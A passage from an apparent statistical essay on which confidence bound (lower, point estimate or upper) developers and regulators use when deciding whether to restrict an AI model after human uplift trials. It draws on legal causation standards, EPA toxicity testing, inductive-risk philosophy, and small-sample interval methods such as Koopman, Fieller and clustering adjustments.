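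Leonel Garza, who was 71 and had a long history of heart disease, died, probably of a heart attack, after less than a month on the painkiller Vioxx. Merck withdrew the drug in 2004, after one of its own trials found it raised cardiovascular risk. A jury awarded Garza's family $7 million in actual damages, but the court held the family had not proved causation. It required at least two sound studies showing "a statistically significant doubling of the risk" in people whose exposure was similar to Garza's.

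One trial had found five times as many heart attacks with Vioxx as with another painkiller, but its patients took double the claimant's dose, for a median of nine months. Two other studies had ratios above 2 that were not statistically significant. A pooled analysis had a ratio of 2.02, with a confidence interval from 1.14 to 3.55. The court accepted that this result was statistically significant but objected that the analysis mixed different doses and durations. Without the high-dose trial, the ratio fell to 1.19.

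The court seems to have used "a significant doubling" to mean an estimate above 2 with a lower bound above 1. This is less demanding than requiring 95% confidence in a doubling, for which the lower bound itself would need to be above 2. The probability of causation is 12% at the lower end of the pooled interval and 72% at the upper end, so the result is good evidence that Vioxx did some harm but poor evidence that it doubled the risk.

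Texas courts are stricter than most. The American Law Institute's draft *Restatement of the Law Third* (2005), a summary of American law by legal scholars and judges, says that most courts don't insist on epidemiological studies in every case, and that a plaintiff who can rule out other known causes raises the probability that the remaining one was responsible. A federal appeals court did ask for a ratio above 2 in 1995, however, according to the law blog Tortini's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks to Infer Specific Causation*.

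### The nuclear workers' programme

The United States also compensates people who developed cancer after working on nuclear weapons. The formula and the 50% threshold are the same, except that exactly 50% is enough. However, Congress told officials to use the upper 99% credibility limit of the probability of causation, which has only a 1% chance of being too low if the model behind it is right. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which wrote the rules, explained in its *Guidelines for Determining the Probability of Causation* (2002) that the high limit reduces the chance of refusing a worker whose cancer was probably caused by radiation. Congress took the standard from an existing scheme for veterans exposed to nuclear explosions.

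Suppose the best estimate is that a worker's radiation dose raised the risk of a particular cancer by 30%, and the 99% upper limit for the risk ratio is 2.2. The table also gives the 95% upper limit, assuming that the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale.

| Point in the distribution | Risk ratio | Probability of causation | Result at the 50% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 1.3 | 23% | No payment |
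| Upper 95% limit | 1.9 | 47% | No payment |
| Upper 99% limit | 2.2 | 55% | Payment |

This worker would lose in a court that required a doubled risk, but the programme would pay medical benefits and a lump sum, which HHS put at $150,000 in 2002. The lower end of the ordinary 95% interval would be about 0.83, so by the lower-bound test the worker has no evidence that the radiation had any effect.

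The upper limit accounts for much more than chance. Under the regulation *Guidelines for Determining Probability of Causation* (eCFR, 2002), the calculation includes uncertainty about the worker's dose, about the effects of different kinds of radiation, and about applying findings from Japanese atomic bomb survivors to Americans. Each of these uncertainties raises the upper limit. A trial's confidence interval would normally leave them out.

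Awkwardly, claimants benefit when scientists know less about their cancer. If more knowledge lowered the upper limit for this worker's cancer to 1.7 without changing the best estimate, the probability would be 41% and the worker would no longer be paid. Some commenters on the draft rules objected that claims for rare cancers would have an unfair advantage. HHS answered that government scientists had grouped rare cancers into broader categories with more data, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

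Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia shows how much the choice of limit can matter. In 2002, HHS assigned it a probability of zero, because most researchers thought radiation did not cause it and no suitable risk model existed. HHS (2012) added it to the programme ten years later. The programme's advisory board agreed that limited evidence was enough to include it because the law required the programme to use the upper 99% limit.

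Even so, most claims fall short of the 50% threshold. In *Program Update*, Marion-Moss (2026) counted 53,209 claims for which government scientists had finished estimating the dose by the end of July 2026, and 26% of them reached it. An upper bound can therefore rule things out in practice if there is enough data to lower it.

HHS also said that nobody should use its findings except to decide these claims. A payment means the government could not confidently rule out radiation as the likely cause, so a plaintiff who presented it to a court as proof of causation would be misusing it.

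### When caution means the lower end

The upper bound is the cautious choice only when larger numbers mean more danger. Toxicologists who set safe limits for chemicals often estimate a benchmark dose, the dose that produces a small, specified amount of harm, such as tumours in an extra 10% of animals. Suppose the estimate is 20 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day and the lower confidence limit is 12. A cautious regulator starts from 12, because the chemical may cause that much harm at that dose, and divides by safety factors to allow for differences between animals and people. A poor study gives a wider interval, which leads to a lower starting point and a stricter limit.

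The same reversal can happen in an uplift trial. If researchers report how long people take with the model as a fraction of the time they take without it, 0.4 is more worrying than 0.9, so the lower end of the interval is the one that matters for safety. Readers need to check what the number measures before they call either end conservative.

### The burden of proof

In a 1980s passage quoted in Tortini's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014), the federal judge Jack Weinstein wrote that a government agency may restrict a toxic substance even if the probability that it causes harm is very low, whereas a court has to require the plaintiff to show a probability above 50%. An agency and a court can reach different results from the same studies because they put the burden of proof on different people, and that determines which end of the interval matters. Someone who has to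 prove that a risk is large needs a high lower bound, and someone who has to prove that it is small needs a low upper bound. IHME's Burden of Proof ratings put the burden on showing that a risk is large, since a risk gets more stars only when the evidence for it is stronger.

In the invented uplift trial, with 40 people per arm, whichever side had the burden of proof would lose. If a government could restrict the model only with an estimate above 2 and a lower bound above 1, roughly what the Texas court asked of each study, it would fail because the lower bound is 0.85. A developer that had to show an upper bound below 2 before releasing the model would also fail, because the upper bound is 7.3. With 400 people per arm and the same success rates, the lower bound would be 1.8 and the upper bound 3.5, so the government would meet its standard but the developer still would not.

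The side with the burden of proof therefore has reason to pay for a bigger trial, while the other side has reason to accept a small one. A trial with 20 people per arm is unlikely to produce evidence against the developer that runs it, which suits the developer if outsiders must prove that the model is dangerous, but the trial is nearly useless to a developer that must prove uplift is low. This is a good argument for putting the burden on developers, who control access to the model before release and can usually afford the research. But doing so can also keep a harmless model off the market while the developer recruits enough people, and that delay has downsides too.

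## What each choice of bound assumes about the cost of errors

A developer can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to release or restrict a model. In a false alarm, it restricts a model whose true uplift is below the threshold, and honest users lose a useful tool. In a miss, it releases a model whose true uplift is above the threshold, and malicious users get more help than the developer meant to allow. For a given trial, any rule that makes one error rarer makes the other more common, so choosing a bound means deciding how much more of one error to accept in exchange for less of the other.

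### The calculation

Suppose the developer can only restrict the model or release it, and each error has a fixed cost. Let p be the probability, given the data, that uplift is above the threshold. If the developer restricts the model, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false alarm. If it releases the model, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Restricting is cheaper when

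p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false alarm,

which rearranges to

p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally harmful, the developer should restrict the model once the probability that it gives malicious users uplift passes 50%. If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 10%.

The formula can also be used to find the relative costs that would justify a given rule. A one-sided 95% lower bound lies above the threshold when p is more than 95%. A developer that waits for this before restricting a model is acting as if a false alarm cost 19 times as much as a miss, because 19/(19 + 1) is 0.95. If it instead restricts the model whenever the 95% upper bound is above the threshold, it acts at any p over 5%, as if a miss cost 19 times as much as a false alarm.

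| The developer restricts the model when this is above the threshold | Probability needed | Implied costs |
|---|---|---|
| Lower end of a two-sided 95% interval | 97.5% | A false alarm costs 39 times as much |
| One-sided 95% lower bound | 95% | A false alarm costs 19 times as much |
| Median | 50% | Equal |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 5% | A miss costs 19 times as much |
| One-sided 99% upper bound | 1% | A miss costs 99 times as much |

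The last row is the standard Congress set for compensating nuclear workers with cancer. By this arithmetic, refusing to pay a worker whose cancer was probably caused by radiation is 99 times as bad as paying one whose cancer was not.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may be ill. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives a cut-off for the probability of illness, equal to the loss from treating a healthy patient divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from failing to treat a sick one. This is the formula above with "treat" in place of "restrict".

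In the invented trial with 40 people per arm, the threshold was a doubling of success. An analyst with no prior opinion would put the probability that uplift exceeds it at 66%, so the developer should restrict the model unless a false alarm is more than about 1.9 times as bad as a miss. The sceptical analyst, who expected a ratio near 1, would put the probability at 39%, so the developer should restrict the model only if a miss is at least 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. The three employees who disagreed about that trial could settle much of their argument by saying how bad they think each error is.

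### What the formula takes for granted

The p in the formula is a Bayesian probability, which a confidence interval doesn't provide. Confidence intervals and Bayesian intervals coincide if the logarithm of the estimated ratio follows a normal distribution and the analyst starts with a flat prior, which favours no value of the log ratio over any other. A flat prior is convenient but implausible, since it makes a true ratio between 100 and 200 as likely as one between 1 and 2. In a small trial, it therefore leaves too much probability on extreme values.

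The cost of a miss is the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, which depends on how many people would try to misuse it, how often they would succeed and what other safeguards would stop them. That expected harm is much less than the harm from a successful attack, though it may still be enormous.

The formula's least realistic assumption is that every mistaken release does the same harm. It treats releasing a model that multiplies an attacker's chances by 30 as no worse than releasing one that multiplies them by 3. Suppose two trials of different models both leave a 5% probability that uplift is above the threshold of 2.8, but one had about ten people per arm and the other about 100. If the model in the smaller trial is over the threshold, its uplift exceeds 2.8 by 1.1 on average, compared with 0.3 for the model in the larger trial. If harm grows in proportion to the excess, the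 expected harm from releasing the model in the smaller trial is about four times as large. The formula therefore understates the case for caution when the interval is wide.

Manski makes a related complaint about significance tests in medicine, which control how often doctors choose the wrong treatment but don't account for how much patients lose when they do. He prefers to judge a rule by its regret, the probability of a wrong choice multiplied by the loss from that choice, and to pick the rule with the smallest worst-case regret. This method needs no prior. In common settings, choosing the treatment that did better in the trial comes close to the best rule. This supports using the point estimate, but only where the two errors are about equally bad.

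### Costs that nobody states

Few researchers who use a 95% bound have decided that a false alarm is 19 times as bad as a miss. Perhaps without noticing, they are managing what philosophers of science call inductive risk, the chance of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. That decision, he wrote, "will depend on how serious a mistake would be". We should want more confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves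 the question in that form.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to animal studies of dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants. A strict significance level misses more toxic effects, so regulators will be too lenient and the public will be harmed, while a lax level will make them too harsh, at industry's expense. Only a better or larger study reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

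Her most interesting example is about classifying data. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers from one influential study on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. On the third, seven experts settled disagreements by majority vote. A pathologist who counts every borderline growth as harmless accepts more missed tumours, and no confidence interval will show this. Graders in an uplift trial make similar decisions about attempts that nearly succeed. Blinding them helps, but if most of the near-successes are in the group with access to the model, a strict grader will still lower the measured uplift.

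One objection is that scientists should only report probabilities and leave the decision to others. Rudner replied that reporting a probability already means accepting a hypothesis, namely that the probability has that value. His reply seems a bit too clever, because a reader who sees the whole interval can apply any cost ratio, while a reader who sees only "no significant uplift" has to accept the researcher's. MacGillivray (2019) wants value judgments to be made in an explicit analysis of the decision, instead of informally inside the risk assessment. An uplift trial can follow that advice fairly well if the researchers publish the interval and the developer publishes the costs it assigns to each kind of error, although the trial will still depend on graders' judgments.

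Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, disputes Rudner's assumption that a scientist must accept or reject each hypothesis. People who have to act don't need to do either. A developer can restrict a model without believing that it is dangerous, just as a homeowner can buy insurance without believing that the house will burn down.

Medical researchers often overlook what their choice of bound assumes about the cost of errors. In an early trial of the drug pair lopinavir–ritonavir for severe COVID-19, 19 of 99 treated patients died, compared with 25 of 100 who received standard care. The confidence interval for the difference ran from 17.3 percentage points fewer deaths to 5.7 points more, and the researchers concluded that the drugs had no observed benefit. Manski objects that this put the burden of proof on the new treatment when there was no good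 standard treatment. Larger trials later found that the drugs did not reduce deaths, but the early trial was too small to establish that.

Advice on AI trials differs widely on which error to avoid. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) says that a miss is the worse error in a study of harmful uplift. It recommends a 5% significance level and at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety, which it suggests setting at a ratio of 5. That allows at most a 5% chance of missing an uplift of that size, whereas medical trials usually accept a 10 to 20% chance of missing a real effect. At that minimum, the two error rates are equal, though people who think a miss is worse might be expected to tolerate more false alarms than misses.

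*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a significance level of 0.005 for novel causal claims. If the test is two-sided, the 99.75% lower bound on the uplift ratio has to be above 1. This standard is reasonable for a scientific claim that others will build on. But a developer that waited for such evidence before restricting a model would be acting as if a false alarm were 399 times as bad as a miss, and the evidence would only have to show that there was some uplift, however small.

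Developers' rules can combine different bounds. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule that Amazon's researchers applied before a release. Experts score attack plans on several scales, and uplift counts as material if the model raises at least one score by 10% of its range and the rise is statistically significant. Both conditions must hold for people who wrote a plan with the model and for people who used it to revise an existing plan.

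In effect, the lower bound has to be above zero and the point estimate has to reach 10%. This is easier to satisfy than requiring the lower bound itself to reach 10%. But the researchers make the rule stricter by dividing the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction), so with 20 comparisons each would have to pass at 0.25%. Requiring both kinds of uplift also makes the rule more likely to miss real effects. If each test independently had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, both would detect it only 64% of the time. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the Bonferroni correction can hide real risks, and want researchers to report corrected and uncorrected results side by side.

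### How often each rule is wrong

Suppose the threshold is a risk ratio of 2.8 and the developer runs a trial with about ten people per arm. If two of ten people succeed without the model and six of ten succeed with it, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is 0.68. With ten times as many people, it falls by a factor of the square root of ten, to about 0.22. The table gives the share of trials that would lead the developer to restrict the model. It assumes that the logarithm of the estimate is normally distributed around the true value with these standard errors, and uses one-sided 95% bounds.

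| True uplift | People per arm | Lower bound above 2.8 | Point estimate above 2.8 | Upper bound above 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 21% | 80% | 99% |
| 5 | 100 | 85% | 99.6% | 100% |
| 2 | 10 | 2% | 31% | 87% |
| 2 | 100 | 0.1% | 6% | 53% |
| 1 (none) | 10 | 0.1% | 6.5% | 55% |
| 1 (none) | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0.1% |

In the small trial, the lower bound is about a third of the estimate and the upper bound is about three times the estimate. The lower bound therefore exceeds 2.8 only if the estimate exceeds 8.6, which is unlikely even when the true uplift is 5. The upper bound exceeds 2.8 whenever the estimate exceeds 0.91, so a developer using it would restrict even a model that appeared to make people slightly worse at the task. In the larger trial, the estimate has to exceed 4.0 under the lower-bound rule and 2.0 under the upper-bound rule, so the rules agree much more often.

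These rates apply when the true uplift is known, while the cost formula starts from the data. The next table connects the two using a hypothetical developer that tests each of its models with ten people per arm. Half of the models have a true uplift of 5 and half have none. The table gives the average cost of errors per model, counting the less costly error as 1.

| Relative cost of the errors | Lower-bound rule | Point estimate | Upper-bound rule |
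|---|---|---|---|
| A false alarm costs 19 times as much | 0.40 | 0.72 | 5.2 |
| Equal | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| A miss costs 19 times as much | 7.5 | 1.9 | 0.34 |

Each rule has the smallest loss of the three at the cost ratio it implies, but its loss can be very large at the opposite ratio. If a miss is 19 times as bad as the other error, the lower-bound rule's loss is about 22 times the upper-bound rule's. The point estimate never has the largest loss of the three, so it is a tolerable compromise for people who cannot agree on how bad each error is. Even so, its loss here is more than five times that of the best rule when a miss is the worse error.

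### Who gains from a small trial

A developer usually decides how large its own trial will be, and it has an incentive to keep the trial small when others have the burden of proof. In the error table, if a model has a true uplift of 5 and regulators look at the lower bound, the developer has a 79% chance of avoiding restrictions with ten people per arm, compared with 15% with 100 people per arm. Inconsistent grading and badly explained tasks also help the developer, because they widen the interval as a small sample does. A developer whose model is harmless has little reason to spend more on a larger trial either, because it would pass the small one 99.9% of the time.

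If regulators look at the upper bound, the developer of a harmless model has a 45% chance of passing the small trial and a 99.9% chance of passing the large one. The developer of the model with an uplift of 5 will almost certainly fail either trial. Its reluctance to pay for a large trial would be informative, provided it suspects the result.

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) faced this problem when regulating factories and sewage works that discharge wastewater into rivers. Laboratories place water fleas, minnows or other organisms in diluted wastewater and compare them with a control group. Under the usual method, the wastewater passes unless the organisms do significantly worse than the controls. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) explains that an imprecise test can therefore pass toxic wastewater,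 while a very precise one can fail wastewater over a trivial difference.

The EPA offered an alternative that presumes the water is toxic. In tests of long-term effects, the discharger has to show that the organisms' average response, such as growth or number of offspring, is above 75% of the controls'. This puts an upper bound on the harm. EPA's *Module 6* (2024), a training course for permit writers, lists as one advantage of this method that it gives dischargers a reason to produce better data. A facility with clean water can run more replicates to improve its chance of passing. According to an excerpt from a California Water Boards staff report, when results are noisy and the measured effect is 25% or more, the new method always declares the water toxic, while the old one is less likely to.

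Depending on the organism, the EPA accepted a 5 to 25% chance of passing water at the toxic limit rather than requiring 95% confidence for every test, partly because of what laboratories could routinely achieve. By the cost formula, a 25% level means that a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 19 times at 5%. The EPA also aimed to fail no more than 5% of samples whose true effect was 10% or less. An AI regulator could likewise put the burden of proof on developers without requiring a 95% upper bound.

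### Restricting a model out of ignorance

One objection to an upper-bound rule is that it can restrict a harmless model because nobody has studied it enough. Dischargers made the same complaint about the EPA's toxicity test. The conference paper *EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)* argues that presuming every sample to be toxic increases the risk of false permit violations. The error table shows that with ten people per arm, the rule would restrict a model with no uplift 55% of the time. With no trial, the upper bound is infinite, and the developer would have to restrict any model, however weak.

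Even a larger trial, with 100 people per arm, would lead to restrictions about half the time on a model with a true uplift of 2, which is below the threshold of 2.8. The trial would need more than 400 people per arm to give that model a 95% chance of passing. Whether this is a fault depends on why the threshold is 2.8. If the developer already set it low to be cautious, also requiring the upper bound to fall below it counts the same caution twice.

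A prior can prevent a small trial from leading to restrictions when it finds no uplift. Suppose a trial with ten people per arm gives a ratio of exactly 1. With a flat prior, the probability that uplift exceeds 2.8 is 6.5%, which is enough for restrictions under a 5% rule. With the sceptical prior, which puts most of its probability on ratios between a quarter and four, it is 1.8%, and the developer would release the model. But an analyst who had expected a ratio around 3, with the same spread on the logarithmic scale, would get 15% from the same data. With a trial this small, the decision depends on the choice of prior. With 100 people per arm and the same ratio of 1, the probability would be close to zero under either of these two priors.

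Manski quotes the statistician James Berger's warning that a rational Bayesian analysis can "be terrible in a practical sense" if the prior is inappropriate. Here the developer has an interest in a sceptical prior, and earlier models that gave little uplift are a poor guide to a more capable successor. A prior is more convincing if someone other than the developer chooses it before seeing the results, and if it rests on evidence about the new model, such as how well it answers laboratory questions without human help.

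### When to collect more data

The cost formula allows two actions, but a developer can often take a third, which is to hold the model back and run a larger trial. In *The irrelevance of inference*, Claxton (1999) separated the decision to gather more evidence from the choice of action. He argued that a health service should pick the treatment with the highest expected benefit after costs, whether or not the difference is statistically significant, and should consider the width of the interval only when deciding whether to pay for more research.

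The value of that research can be estimated for the trial with ten people per arm and a ratio of 1, if a false alarm costs $10 million and a miss costs $190 million. These figures are invented, chosen so that a miss costs 19 times as much as a false alarm. With a flat prior, the expected cost is about $12.4 million (6.5% of $190 million) for releasing the model and about $9.4 million for restricting it. Restricting is slightly better, and perfect knowledge of the true uplift would be worth $9.4 million.

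No trial gives perfect knowledge, but adding 90 people to each arm would reduce the expected cost of errors to about $1.2 million. The extra data are worth about $8 million, before subtracting the price of the trial and the cost of delay. That would easily justify spending even the $1.9 million that Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial cost. If the first trial had instead had 100 people per arm and found a ratio of 1, perfect knowledge would be worth less than $200, because almost no result could change the decision.

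Collecting more data does not always require a trial large enough for conventional significance. Manski describes a melanoma trial with 1,939 patients that compared observation with surgery to remove lymph nodes. Its designers had accepted a 17% chance of missing a difference of five percentage points in survival, which is a regret of 0.0085. Manski and a colleague calculated that 488 patients would have been enough to keep the regret that low, using a measure of welfare that also counted the main side effect of surgery.

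It also matters whether the developer can reverse its decision. *Uncertainty, Evidence and Irrecoverable Costs* (Claxton, Palmer and colleagues, 2011) covers the approval of health technologies whose costs cannot be recovered if the decision later changes. An AI developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if a later trial goes badly, although any harm in the meantime is permanent. Waiting is worth more when the developer plans to release the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because it can't recall them once people have downloaded them.

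Vaccaro and colleagues note that a large trial can take months while new models appear from week to week, and *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes laboratory trials as impractical to run for every release. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using past trials to learn how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then forecasting a new model's uplift from its scores. They would still test with people in spot checks and when a model's forecast is too high. The forecast could also supply the prior. The value-of-information calculation suggests running trials when the forecast is a little below the threshold as well, since a result could still change the decision.

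## Computing the bound from a small trial

A developer that runs a trial has to turn counts of successes and failures into a confidence interval. With ten people in each arm, the choice of method can move the lower bound from one side of 1 to the other, although all reasonable methods give nearly the same answer when each arm has hundreds of people.

### The log method

Take again the small trial in which two of ten people succeed with only the internet and six of ten succeed with the model. The risk ratio is 3.0. A ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit, so statisticians compute the interval on the logarithm of the ratio and convert the ends back. The standard error of the logarithm is

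SE = √(1/x₁ − 1/n₁ + 1/x₀ − 1/n₀),

where x₁ of n₁ people succeed with the model and x₀ of n₀ succeed without it. *An Epidemiologic Approach for Estimating Risk Reduction and Asymptotic Power* derives it from the error in each success rate. A rate p measured in n people has variance p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by p² gives the approximate variance of its logarithm, which works out as 1/x − 1/n.

Here the standard error is √(1/6 − 1/10 + 1/2 − 1/10), or 0.68. The logarithm of 3 is 1.10, so the 95% interval on the log scale is 1.10 ± 1.96 × 0.68, or −0.24 to 2.44. Exponentiating both ends gives an interval for the ratio of 0.79 to 11.4. With 100 people per arm and the same success rates, the interval runs from 2.0 to 4.6.

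The two successes in the internet arm account for 86% of the variance. The ratio would have been 6 if only one person there had succeeded, and 2 if three had.

Readers can also work backwards from a published 95% interval. They can find the standard error by subtracting the logarithm of the lower end from the logarithm of the upper end and dividing by 3.92, then use it to compute a bound at any other confidence level. In this trial, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.98.

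### Methods for small counts

The log method assumes that the logarithm of the ratio follows a bell curve across repeated trials, which is a poor approximation when only two people in one arm succeed. If nobody in one arm succeeds, the formula divides by zero and gives no interval. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2011), in *Recommended confidence intervals for two independent binomial proportions*, advise against the log method with fewer than 75 people per arm.

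For ratios they prefer Koopman's score interval, which Hong and colleagues used for their laboratory trial. It tests every possible ratio φ in turn. For each one, the analyst finds the pair of success rates, p̃₁ and p̃₀, that have exactly that ratio and fit the data best. The ratio stays in the 95% interval if

(p̂₁ − φp̂₀)² / [p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + φ²p̃₀(1 − p̃₀)/n₀] ≤ 3.84,

where p̂₁ and p̂₀ are the observed rates and 3.84 is 1.96 squared. For φ = 1, the best-fitting rate is 40% in both arms. The left side is then 3.33, so a ratio of 1 stays in the interval, though only just.

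The table also includes a Bayesian analysis, which starts by assuming that every success rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely in each arm.

| Method, for 2 of 10 against 6 of 10 | Two-sided 95% interval | One-sided 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.79 to 11.4 | 0.98 |
| Koopman score | 0.93 to 11.3 | 1.10 |
| Bayesian, uniform priors | 0.90 to 10.1 | 1.05 |

The trial's one-sided bound shows uplift under two methods but not under the log method. The stricter Fisher's exact test also doesn't show uplift, with a one-sided p-value of 8.5%. A developer could therefore reach either conclusion by choosing its method after seeing the data, so it should name the method in advance.

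Exact methods account for every result the trial could have produced and guarantee that the interval contains the true ratio at least 95% of the time, which usually makes the interval wide. Fagerland and colleagues compared methods on a trial of adrenaline for children in cardiac arrest, in which seven of 34 survived a day on the standard dose and one of 34 on a high dose. The ratio is 7. The log interval runs from 0.91 to 54, and Koopman's from 1.21 to 43. Two exact intervals have similar lower ends, 1.15 and 1.22, but their upper ends are 89 and 181. Using an exact method can therefore make little difference when someone wants to show uplift, but make it much harder to rule uplift out.

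If nobody succeeds with only the internet and four of ten succeed with the model, the estimated ratio is infinite. Koopman's interval runs from 1.27 to infinity, which seems right because the data put no upper limit on the ratio. A common fix for the log method, adding half a success to each arm, gives an interval from 0.55 to 147, and the 147 comes mostly from the added half.

A method can have the right overall error rate but put too much of the error at one end of the interval. *Confidence Intervals for Independent Proportions in R*, a software guide, notes that this imbalance is worse for ratios than for differences and recommends a version of the score method that corrects for it. Its companion page, *Confidence intervals for Proportions*, warns that some exact methods guarantee the error rate only for both ends combined. The exact method that Fagerland and colleagues prefer is one of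 these, so it's a doubtful choice for anyone who will use only the lower bound.

### Error bars in small AI evaluations

The same problem affects tests of AI models without human participants. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions and checked how often the usual error bars contained the true score. These error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which justifies using a bell curve for large samples. Even with 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the score is certain. The bootstrap, which estimates the error by resampling the data, also gave intervals that were too narrow.

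Large-sample intervals for a difference between two groups have the same fault. In the trial with ten people per arm, the usual formula gives a difference of 40 percentage points with an interval from 1 to 79, so the model appears to help. Newcombe's score method, which Fagerland and colleagues consider a good alternative for small groups, gives −2 to 67. For ratios, they found that the log interval is usually too wide. Here the usual interval for the difference is too narrow and the log interval for the ratio is too wide, so a reader who judges by the lower bound would find uplift with the difference but not with the ratio.

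Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals for comparing two models. Their main simulations favoured the Bayesian analysis by drawing the true scores from the same distribution it assumed. With other distributions, it generally did no worse than the large-sample method.

### Ratios of average scores

Many trials mark a written plan out of 100 instead of recording success or failure, and then divide one average by the other. Fieller's method gives an interval for such a ratio. Let a be the average with the model, b the average without it, and s_a and s_b their standard errors. If the true ratio is φ, then a − φb should be close to zero, so the interval contains every φ for which

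(a − φb)² ≤ 3.84 (s_a² + φ²s_b²).

Suppose the averages are 50 and 20, with standard errors of 7 and 6. The ratio is 2.5 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 6.2. (With very few people, the 3.84 should be somewhat larger.) If the standard error of the lower average is 11 instead of 6, the interval runs from 1.1 upward without limit, because the data are then compatible with a true lower average near zero, and dividing by a number near zero can give an arbitrarily large ratio.

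*Ratios* (2007), a guide to these limits, cites a theorem showing why some intervals must be unbounded. Unless the true denominator is safely away from zero, any method that always gives finite limits can miss the true ratio far more often than its stated confidence level implies. The guide also warns against reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite, because that changes the actual confidence level.

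With the bootstrap, the analyst draws new groups from the participants at random, allowing repeats, and recomputes the ratio thousands of times. The middle 95% of these ratios form the interval. This works reasonably well for average scores in larger trials. In the 2-of-10 trial, however, about 11% of the resampled internet groups would contain no successes, so the upper end would be infinite. Special versions of the bootstrap avoid some of these problems, but resampling can't add information to a sample of ten people.

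### When the control group almost never succeeds

Suppose one of 100 people succeeds with only the internet and five of 100 succeed with the model. The ratio is 5, with a Koopman interval from 0.79 to 32. The difference is 4 percentage points, with a Newcombe interval from −1 to 10. Neither interval rules out zero uplift, but the upper bound on the difference is much more informative, because it means the model probably adds no more than about ten successes per 100 people. The upper bound of 32 on the ratio sounds far more alarming, and is that high because the control rate could be close to zero.

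A weakness of the difference is that it depends heavily on how hard the task is. If a real attack is much harder than the proxy task, a gain of 4 points on the proxy is weak evidence of the size of the gain in real attacks. A ratio might apply better to real attacks, but that is an assumption the trial can't test.

A high success rate in the control group also limits how large the ratio can be. If 60% succeed with only the internet, a model that made everyone succeed would have a ratio of only 1.67. No model can reach a threshold of 2.8 when the control rate is above 36%. Researchers should therefore report both groups' success rates along with the ratio and the difference, and developers should check that a trial's results could cross their threshold.

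### Teams and graders

The formulas so far treat every participant as independent. People who work in a team share ideas and mistakes, so five teammates provide less information than five people working alone. The effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where n is the number of people, m is the size of each team, and r is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that lies between teams rather than within them. If r is 0, teammates are no more alike than strangers. If r is 1, each team counts as one person.

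With 100 people per arm in teams of five and an r of 0.3, the effective sample size per arm is 100/2.2, or about 45. *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) uses effective counts like this in the log method. For success rates of 20% and 60%, this adjustment reduces the lower bound from 2.0 to 1.6. If each team submits a single plan, the sample size is the number of teams.

Graders create the same problem when each one marks many plans. If two graders split the 40 plans from one arm and r is only 0.1, those plans provide about as much information as 14 independent ones. When the same graders mark both arms in equal numbers, a harsh grader lowers both averages, and much of the effect cancels in the difference between them.

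Having several experts mark the same plan doesn't increase the number of participants either. In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues had four to six experts mark each plan, adding an extra one when two disagreed widely, and averaged the marks into one score per plan. If they had counted five marks on each of 45 plans as 225 results, with a correlation of 0.8 between marks of the same plan, the effective sample size would have been only about 54.

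The formula has been fairly accurate on real AI tests. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, applied it to programming tasks drawn from different software projects. Forty tasks from just two projects gave about as much information as 26 tasks chosen at random. The formula gives about 23, with an r of 0.037. Qiu got closer predictions by also accounting for the small number of projects available.

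A trial with very few teams can't estimate r well from its own data. When Qiu computed 95% intervals by resampling whole projects, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time for tests built from two projects, and never for tests built from one. Using a value of r from earlier trials or a pilot is therefore safer, although a small pilot gives only a rough estimate.

### Several tasks

Most trials have more than one task, and the right correction depends on the claim. If a model gives no uplift on any of five independent tasks, there is still a 23% chance that at least one of the five one-sided 95% lower bounds will exceed 1. A researcher who wants to claim that at least one task shows uplift has to allow for this. The Bonferroni correction does so by using a 99% lower bound for each task. For a task with success rates of 20% and 60%, this reduces the lower bound from 2.1 to 1.8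 with 100 people per arm, and from 0.98 to 0.61 with ten.

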